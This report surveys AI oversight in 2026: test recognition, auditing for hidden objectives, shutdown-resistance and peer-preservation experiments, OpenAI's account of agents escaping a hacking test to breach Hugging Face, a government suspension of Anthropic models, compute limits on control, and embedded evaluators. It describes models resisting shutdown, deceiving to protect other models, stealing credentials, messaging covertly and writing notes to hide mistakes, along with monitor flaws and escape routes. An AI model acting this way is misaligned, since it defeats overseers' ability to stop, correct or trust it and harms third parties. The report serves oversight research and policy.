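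Developers can also test the effect of recognition by changing a model's internal activity. In an experiment quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to test recognition in the model of that name. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the operator, while other results changed little. This could mean ordinary tests underestimate misuse. But the same patterns may also help the model recognise a harmful request, in which case suppressing them would make it less careful in real use too. Unlike a count of written remarks, this method estimates how much recognition affects behaviour, though it is uncertain what the estimate means.

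### Why planted objectives may be easier to find

In the auditing game, the researchers knew that the model had a hidden objective and could tell the teams whether they had found it. Nobody knows in advance whether a new frontier model has one, so a team that finds no hidden objective may have missed it.

The researchers may also have made the objective easier to find by planting it through documents that described it in words, which the teams could look for. An objective that develops because training happens to reward it might have no such documents. It might be a loose collection of habits and appear only in some situations, which would make it harder to recognise as an objective. Probes have a related weakness because they are trained on answers that researchers have labelled as deceptive, and many of those come from models following an instruction to deceive. Deception that a model learned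 for another reason might produce different internal activity.

These are reasons to expect a lower success rate, but nobody knows how much lower. Some features could carry over, for example if models represent deception in much the same way whatever the reason for it. Researchers could find out by testing auditors on faults that nobody planted. Developers often discover unwanted behaviour only after a model is in use. A developer could then give auditors a copy of the model from before the discovery, mixed with models in which it knows of no such fault, without telling them which is which. If the auditors found most of the faults and raised few false alarms, the success of the 2025 game would be much stronger evidence that auditing works in practice.

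### Comparing tests with real use

Researchers can measure part of what is in dispute about recognition, because developers hold records of what their models do outside tests. The November study of Codex is a start, but OpenAI ran it on its own models. An independent team could repeat it with several developers, selecting situations from real records, building tests to match them, and having graders assess both without knowing which were which. The team should publish its predictions and scoring rules beforehand, since METR's experience shows how much results can depend on them.

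Detecting a difference in rare violations takes large samples. Suppose a model breaks its permissions in 0.2 per cent of real sessions but only 0.1 per cent of tests. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the team would need about 23,500 sessions of each kind, which is feasible for a widely used coding agent. Matched situations may still differ in ways that nobody noticed, so the team should also add and remove signs of a test at random, as peralice did with one sentence.

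If the difference stayed small across several generations of models, and adding signs of a test had little effect, regulators could reasonably use test results to estimate how often common violations occur in real use. If the difference were large and varied in direction, they could still use tests to find faults but not to estimate rates. Neither result would settle the question for violations too rare to appear in either set of records. For example, the UK AI Security Institute notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's tests might not catch this.

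OpenAI now combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for faults. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the company believes the combination gives stronger evidence than any one method. Infobae reports that the agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such a search can establish that a model does something, but not how often it does it in real use. To estimate how many faults the search misses, OpenAI could have two independent teams examine the same model and compare their lists. If each team found 20 faults and only five appeared on both lists, there would probably be many more that neither had found.

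## Can outsiders stop an AI system, and for how long will that hold?

A fault that testers miss does less harm if someone can stop the system soon after the fault appears. Optimists think this is usually possible, because other people control the machines an agent runs on and can cancel the accounts it uses. Sceptics reply that an off switch is useless if nobody notices the problem, that a capable agent might interfere with the switch, and that AI is becoming less dependent on large data centres.

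### Ways to stop an agent

Four measures are available for almost any agent that runs in a data centre. Governments usually have to act through one of the parties in the middle column.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the agent's credentials | Whoever granted them: the developer, a cloud provider or a customer | The model itself, and any access the agent obtained by other means |
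| Cut its network access | The developer, the cloud provider or an internet service provider | Work inside the isolated machines, and anything the agent has already set up elsewhere |
| End the job | The developer, or the cloud provider that rents out the machines | Other jobs that use the same model |
| Power off the chips | The site's operator or its electricity company | Copies at other sites; the stored weights also survive |

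OpenAI needed most of these in July 2026, after agents in an internal test of hacking ability got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the clean-up. Early on 20 July, staff ended six workloads created by agents, disabled 311 file repositories the agents were using to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had set up. Later that day they restricted outgoing network traffic and blocked the test from running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July they found another checkpoint from that family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

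OpenAI took nine days to find the last copy of a model, even with its own engineers and records. An outsider verifying a company's claim that it has stopped every copy of a model would need an inventory of everything the company runs, because the claim is true only if no copy is still running.

None of these measures needs the agent's cooperation. Engineers can also test an agent by announcing a shutdown, leaving the agent some way to interfere, and watching what it does. A forced shutdown reveals very little about whether the agent would have complied. An agent that interferes in a test may still be harmless in a system where it cannot reach the switch.

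### Do models resist being shut down?

The best-known tests of compliance come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that first reported them in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the fullest version, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

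Those models had an instruction to finish a task and no instruction to accept the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to accept it, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when the researchers explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and it still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when they told it that this instruction outranked every other.

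Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, then studied the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They read the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. Once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad adds that it also disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained that they were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model with a survival motive should have resisted more, so this is fairly strong evidence against such a motive in this task. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week replication with OpenAI's o4-mini that also favoured DeepMind's explanation, although such a small project adds little evidence.

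Researchers on both sides now mostly attribute the behaviour to a drive to complete the task, but they still disagree about how worrying that is. One commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* objected that "ambiguity" is the wrong word. In this commenter's view, the model recognises that staying on would help it reach its goal, but that reason is too weak to override an explicit order. If so, researchers should measure how strong the reason is and whether more training on long tasks strengthens it. Another commenter replied that the experiment provides little evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation.

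Theory also gives a reason to expect AI systems to resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent whose choices satisfy six assumptions will try to prevent its shutdown when it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, and will try to cause its shutdown when it prefers what would follow. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the switch. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when he asks.

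Thorstad does not deny that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he gives four reasons why Palisade's results are weak evidence that future models would resist when the stakes are catastrophic: the task involved no serious harm, the results come from a single study of a single task, most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models, and clearer instructions removed it. The first two reasons are sound. The third is right only about the runs in which models were told to accept the shutdown. Without that instruction, three models resisted most of the time. As for the fourth, clearer instructions help an operator who has thought of them in advance, but in a real emergency the order to stop may conflict with instructions that somebody else wrote months earlier.

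Later experiments tested whether models protect each other. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to keep other AI systems from being shut down, although nobody had told them to (OECD AI Incidents Monitor, *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders*, 2026). The researchers suggested that the cause might be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This matters most for companies that use one AI system to monitor another, because the monitor might fail to report a system it expects people to shut down.

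These experiments show that some models can interfere with a shutdown and sometimes do. Compliance in every test is much weaker evidence that a model won't interfere, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Operators therefore have good reason to put the switch where the agent can't reach it. Even a 2 per cent rate of resistance would leave about 20 of every 1,000 agents running.

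### A switch helps only if somebody notices

A drive to finish the task was also behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had trained the research model mainly responsible to be highly persistent, and its agents were looking for material that would help them solve the test. Before the attack, agents had already misused an internal server that supplied them with software packages. The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how long each episode lasted:

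| What the agents did | Began | Noticed | Stopped | Start to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet through the software server | 26 May | Around the same day, by an OpenAI team | 5 July, when OpenAI took the server offline | 40 days |
| Took administrator control of the server | 26 June | 27 June, after an automatic alert | 5 July | 9 days |
| Reached the internet again and, on 11–13 July, broke into Hugging Face | 8 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 20 July for the test; 29 July for the last related checkpoint | 12 to 21 days |
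| Broke out of a test machine into OpenAI's cloud systems | 19 July | 19 July, after an automatic alert | 20 July | About a day |

OpenAI could have ended the test at any point, and in the first two episodes somebody at the company knew that something was wrong. After the alert on 27 June, the staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The test ended only after the agents overloaded the server and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not yet understood why the agents' messages to each other mattered.

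Hugging Face could defend its own systems but had no way to stop the agents at their source. It contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that containment took two days after Hugging Face detected the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files, and its own investigation had found an OpenAI server's address. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, so a routine way to exchange such records might have shortened the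 delay. Most of these dates come from OpenAI, and the outside investigators it invited examined only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes.

The fourth episode was the shortest, but it shows how much agents can do in a few hours. An automatic alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43 the agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. OpenAI dates the first containment measures to the early hours of 20 July.

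OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. It expects them to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under these limits, staff would have paused the work on 19 July by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

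OpenAI says that the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement about an incident it had already studied. The monitoring also relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI found to be less dependable evidence in its Astra model. Under a strict time limit, three false alarms a day, each pausing work for an hour, would cut the affected work's running time by an eighth. That loss would put pressure on staff to dismiss alarms quickly.

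### When a government ordered a stop

The clearest example of an outsider stopping a frontier model began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. By the next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) had reported that both models were offline for all customers and that a US official had confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce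 Department.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day, after a 19-day interruption. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also refuses harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

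The order shows that a government can cut off users' access to a hosted model within about a day. Any customer could confirm the cutoff by trying to use the model, but outsiders could not have checked in the same way whether Anthropic's foreign employees had stopped using it inside the company. The order restricted only access. It did not require Anthropic to delete the weights, and the company's other models stayed online.

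The order may not have reduced any danger. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that the order did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But if the claim is right, anyone who wanted to find those vulnerabilities could have switched to another model the same evening.

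The legal basis may not last either. The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which normally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of these powers over a model, and over remote access to it, as novel. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department advised that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that some legislators doubt they already cover it. One Anthropic customer has asked a court to strike the order down. The official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

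Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process grounded in technical facts. That process would probably be slower than ordering a block by letter. A law could allow for both speed and transparency, for example with an emergency order that expires after a few days unless the government publishes its evidence.

### How the leverage could disappear

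Switching off one company's service is much easier than stopping everyone from building or running a dangerous model. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses the harder problem. He considers a possible agreement that would ban training above a certain amount of compute and gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. He identifies 15 developments that could make it unworkable, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

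| Group | Examples | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Untracked chips spread; new chip factories escape tracking | With difficulty |
| Training | Training takes less compute; better methods spread it over many small sites | Almost impossible for the first, difficult for the second |
| Models | A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases its weights | Almost impossible |
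| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI; AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections | Difficult for the first, possible for the other two |

These developments reinforce each other. A hidden stock of 5,000 chips matters little while a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train, but it could be enough to train one a few years later. Once somebody has trained such a model, controlling training is no longer enough, and governments would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it.

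Dependence on an AI system leaves outsiders able to shut it down but makes people less willing to do so. Barnett's proposed agreement would therefore let people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. The June order did not test severe dependence, since customers could turn to other models. An order covering every leading model at once would be much more disruptive.

The most extreme case is what researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model can obtain computing power, copy its own weights to new machines and adapt to attempts to shut it down, all without human help. OpenAI's agents showed some of the necessary skills in July, when they found credentials, used other people's machines and set up accounts that would outlast a single session. To run elsewhere, a model would also need to take its weights out and keep control of suitable chips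 without the owner noticing. Barnett cites a RAND report on last resorts against such a system, including shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding. He also notes that a model could spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm.

Some of the leverage should last longer. Barnett points out that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so chip production will probably stay concentrated for some years. Relatively few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a secret programme that recruited the best of them might attract attention, at least until AI systems can do the research themselves.

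### How fast is training getting cheaper?

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is r, a training run that takes N chips today would take N/r^t chips after t years, assuming that the chips are equally fast and the run lasts equally long. For a run that takes 100,000 chips today:

| Annual factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 1,000 are enough |
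|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 (for comparison) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 | 1,700 | 28 | Less than one | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The last two columns matter because Koopmanschap and Barten found that data centres get much harder to detect when they have fewer than about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the low rate, governments would have about two years before a run of this kind could fit into a site of that size. At the high rate, they would have seven months, which is less time than most treaties take to negotiate.

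Progress at the high figure's rate must slow down at some point, because the table shows that after three years the run would need less than half a chip. Memory would probably become a limit even earlier. Twenty-eight H100s have about 2.2 terabytes of memory in total. The weights of a top open model would fill nearly half of that, and training usually requires several times as much memory as the weights alone. Better methods might produce equally capable models that are much smaller, but that would be a further advance, which the estimate does not guarantee.

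An estimate can also be too high if it relies on a few benchmarks, because developers can train a small model to do well on known tests without matching the larger model's general ability. Some cheap models learn from the answers of expensive ones, so their full cost includes that of the expensive model. An evader could not use this shortcut without access to a frontier model, though access as an ordinary customer might be enough.

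These objections weaken the case for 60 much more than the case for 3, and even at 3 the required number of chips falls by 96 per cent in three years. Faster chips would make it fall more quickly. An agreement that limited research could slow the fall, and Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits of this kind. They would be hard to enforce, because a new training method can be shared in a short document.

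A more basic objection is that the calculation assumes a fixed level of capability. The most capable models of 2029 will probably still need enormous data centres, so governments could keep their leverage over those models while losing it over models as capable as today's. Whether that is enough depends on what makes a model dangerous. If defenders with newer models can fix software faster than attackers with older ones can exploit it, the older models become less of a threat. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon may remain dangerous however good newer models become.

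### Finding out how long the leverage will last

Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and therefore recommends acting early. The rate at which the compute needed for training falls is easier to measure. Each year an independent team could try to match a fixed model using as little compute as possible, with secret tests so that nobody could train for them. The team should count the compute behind any larger model whose answers it used, and publish the result with and without that amount. If the original run took 100,000 chips, about 33,000 would be enough after one year at the low rate, and 1,700 at the high rate. One year's result would rule out at least one end of the range for that kind of model, provided the team was good enough to find the best available methods.

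Unannounced drills could measure how well the switches work. A separate team would start a few extra copies of one model in places unknown to the staff responsible for stopping it. A regulator would then order the developer to stop every copy that was not serving customers. The time the staff took to find the last copy could be compared with the nine days OpenAI needed in July. A second drill could simulate a violation without an order, to measure how long the company takes to notice.

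To learn how much people depend on AI models, researchers could ask Anthropic's customers how quickly they found a substitute during the 19 days without Fable and what work they had to abandon. If most switched to another developer's model within hours, stopping one company causes little disruption but also achieves little, and governments should plan for orders that cover several developers at once. If many could not switch, stopping a model is already disruptive, and hospitals, banks and public services should have to show that they can work without it for a while.

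## What do outside evaluators learn inside an AI company?

Much of what outsiders know about the July attack on Hugging Face comes from records that only OpenAI held, including the times of its alerts and the list of model copies still running. Nobody could have learned these things by questioning the model. Many evaluators therefore want developers to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Supporters think they could verify claims about how a company trains, uses and controls its models. Critics reply that the company chooses the evaluators, decides what they see and can withhold some of their findings.

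### The case for working inside

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through a remote interface, shortly before release. Some argue that this misses behaviour that appears during training or while the company uses the model internally, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives an example from OpenAI's own research. While GPT-5.6 Sol was still in training, it began writing notes that advised later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who read the training records might notice these notes, but one who tested only the finished model might see just that it admitted few mistakes.

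The case for giving evaluators deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, is stronger when models can recognise tests, as Apollo Research (2026) argued in May. Apollo also argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, takes different skills from building models. One outside group could develop those skills and use them at several companies. It could also examine secret training records and publish only its conclusion. Apollo would gain business from such work, and it concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn.

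*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, points out that many risks depend on which tasks a company gives its agents, what permissions they have and who reads the alerts. METR found an example in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. A flaw caused the system to misclassify some of the agents' traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

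Charnock and colleagues add that working in the company's office can be safer than connecting remotely. Remote evaluators need passwords and other credentials that an attacker might steal, while visitors can use the company's computers in a locked room. But visitors may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping them away from such projects and making them wait before they join a competitor, as some US bank examiners must before working for a bank they supervised.

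The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside evaluators bring independence and fresh perspectives, but it sees their work as a complement to that of internal safety teams, who know the systems better. That is reasonable, though the internal team's knowledge does not help an outsider who cannot confirm what the team reports.

### Four levels of assurance

Even when auditors have good access, it can be unclear how far to trust their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors need more access to the model's internals, the training process, how the company allocates compute, its internal decisions and its staff.

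At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors need more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3, auditors would rely even less on the company's word. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

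Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet, and they propose research and pilot audits to make them feasible. The top level is so demanding because an auditor who wants to rule out deception must know that the records are complete and that nobody has altered them. Tamper-proof records of everything a data centre computes would help, but they exist only as designs and prototypes. Interviews would also help if employees felt free to talk. An embedded evaluator with a staff login has much better information than an outside tester, but still gets most of it from systems that the company runs.

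Audits also go out of date. A finding about an agent's permissions may be wrong a week later, after an update to the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes.

### Proposed terms for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an evaluation starts. They focus on risks from a developer's internal use of AI.

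| Question | Options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; the alignment of models | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
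| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at set intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, confidentiality, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
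| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government | A senior employee, then the board; eventually a government if these fail |

One of their suggestions for reassuring developers, a contract that might let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, could undo much of this. A company that expected a bad report could leave, and readers would see only the reports of companies that stayed. At the very least, the evaluators should be free to announce that the company withdrew.

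The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, overlaps with these recommendations but puts more weight on independence. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write. The companies they assess do not own them, give them other significant business or pay them according to their findings.
- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose disagreements.
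- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board without going through management. Redactions are narrow and subject to a time limit.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding would survive such findings.
- Access matches that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

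The letter's signatories don't regard embedded evaluation as a replacement for wider public transparency or for access by other researchers. They include the heads of several evaluation organisations, who have an interest in more such work, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

### What evaluators have done so far

Three embedded assessments had taken place by the end of August 2026, all of them small. Two larger arrangements followed in the autumn.

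| Assessment | People | Time | Access | Right to publish | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | Three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal agents | Public report, with redactions | Several unknown vulnerabilities |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face attack, July and August | 3 | Six days on site | Agents' transcripts and other records, but no queries to the model | Public report | The scale and apparent motive of the attack |
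| METR and Redwood Research pilot at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | 2 | Three weeks | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Gaps in monitoring |
| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | 6 | Ongoing | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; narrow redactions | None at the announcement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced 16 November | 6 | Four months | Records and models relevant to agreed questions | Two reports, with limits on the evidence | None at the announcement |

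The investigation of the Hugging Face attack produced the most important findings. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The report gave the public an account of the incident that did not come from OpenAI alone.

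Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, did this work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice. To read every message and file themselves during their six days, each would have had to read about 3,900 a day, or one every seven seconds. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

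An unreliable reader could do more damage to some findings than to others. A simple program can count messages, and a person can confirm that a particular agent attacked a particular server, but a conclusion about what hundreds of agents were trying to achieve depends much more on judgement. People could partly remedy this by reading a random sample. If they checked 300 of the agents' classifications and found 30 wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 7 and 14 per cent. Readers could then decide which conclusions would still hold with that many errors.

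The investigators also could not query the model or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post from August, lists experiments that unrestricted access would allow. For example, researchers could tell the model that OpenAI staff would watch the test closely, then measure whether it attacked less often. The result might indicate whether the model knew OpenAI would object, which is hard to establish from transcripts alone. Being on site did help in a smaller way, because when the first set of transcripts proved too limited, the investigators asked for a fuller set and questioned OpenAI about how it had compiled the data.

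METR and Redwood Research tested how an embedded evaluation would work in a separate pilot at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the computers they used never left the building. The researchers found gaps in monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the gaps affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the pilot, so the findings describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July.

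OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they could not independently disclose the redactions. This arrangement suited a trial meant mainly to help OpenAI repair its defences, but it gave outsiders little to check.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are considerably stronger. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working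 on alignment risk.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

METR had already reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated version that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix on the differences. This lets readers see how an evaluator's opinion changed after contact with the company. Because METR was reviewing documents, it relied more on Anthropic's account of its own systems than an embedded team would need to.

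Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level, where evaluators examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after its current review.

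### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI divided its first phase of embedded assessments among four organisations. Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
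3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three are claims that something is absent, so Apollo's records will matter more than a simple verdict. To support the third, for example, Apollo would have to explain how much internal use it searched and how likely that search was to detect an attempt.

METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can choose what to investigate in that run and can query its saved checkpoints. In the second, it will test OpenAI's monitors, though the parties were still discussing the scope in November. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are sufficient. It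 also expects to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses safety results when deciding whether to release a model.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. It will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work could make models safer, but it resembles consulting more than auditing, and only some of what Goodfire learns will help an outsider check OpenAI's claims.

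### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. The November agreements fall short of that. Apollo can study only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, and any follow-up on confidential matters must go through OpenAI. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that METR's task was "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

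Mowshowitz also concludes that these terms do not meet Altman's commitment, but he welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. He considers all four organisations good choices.

OpenAI replies that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, adds that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The lack of a standard explains some caution, but Anthropic had agreed to broader terms a month earlier, so at least one large developer was evidently able to give broader access. The limits on contact with staff especially hinder evaluators looking for a hidden problem, because they may not know in advance who has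 noticed it.

Redaction is harder to judge, since some information about a model could help criminals or competitors. OpenAI has promised Apollo not to withhold data or request redactions merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain how any redaction limits them. But OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers would then have to decide how far to trust Apollo.

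Under a separate rule, Apollo may publish what it learned from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can announce the refusal. The rule may keep a careless remark from becoming a published accusation, but it might also keep an employee's true warning from reaching the public if no document supports it.

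### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide who assesses them. An organisation that wants to be invited back may hesitate to embarrass the company, even if nobody asks it to be lenient. Payment by the audited company adds to this pressure, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into alternatives. They also propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts to stop companies from seeking out auditors who accept weaker terms.

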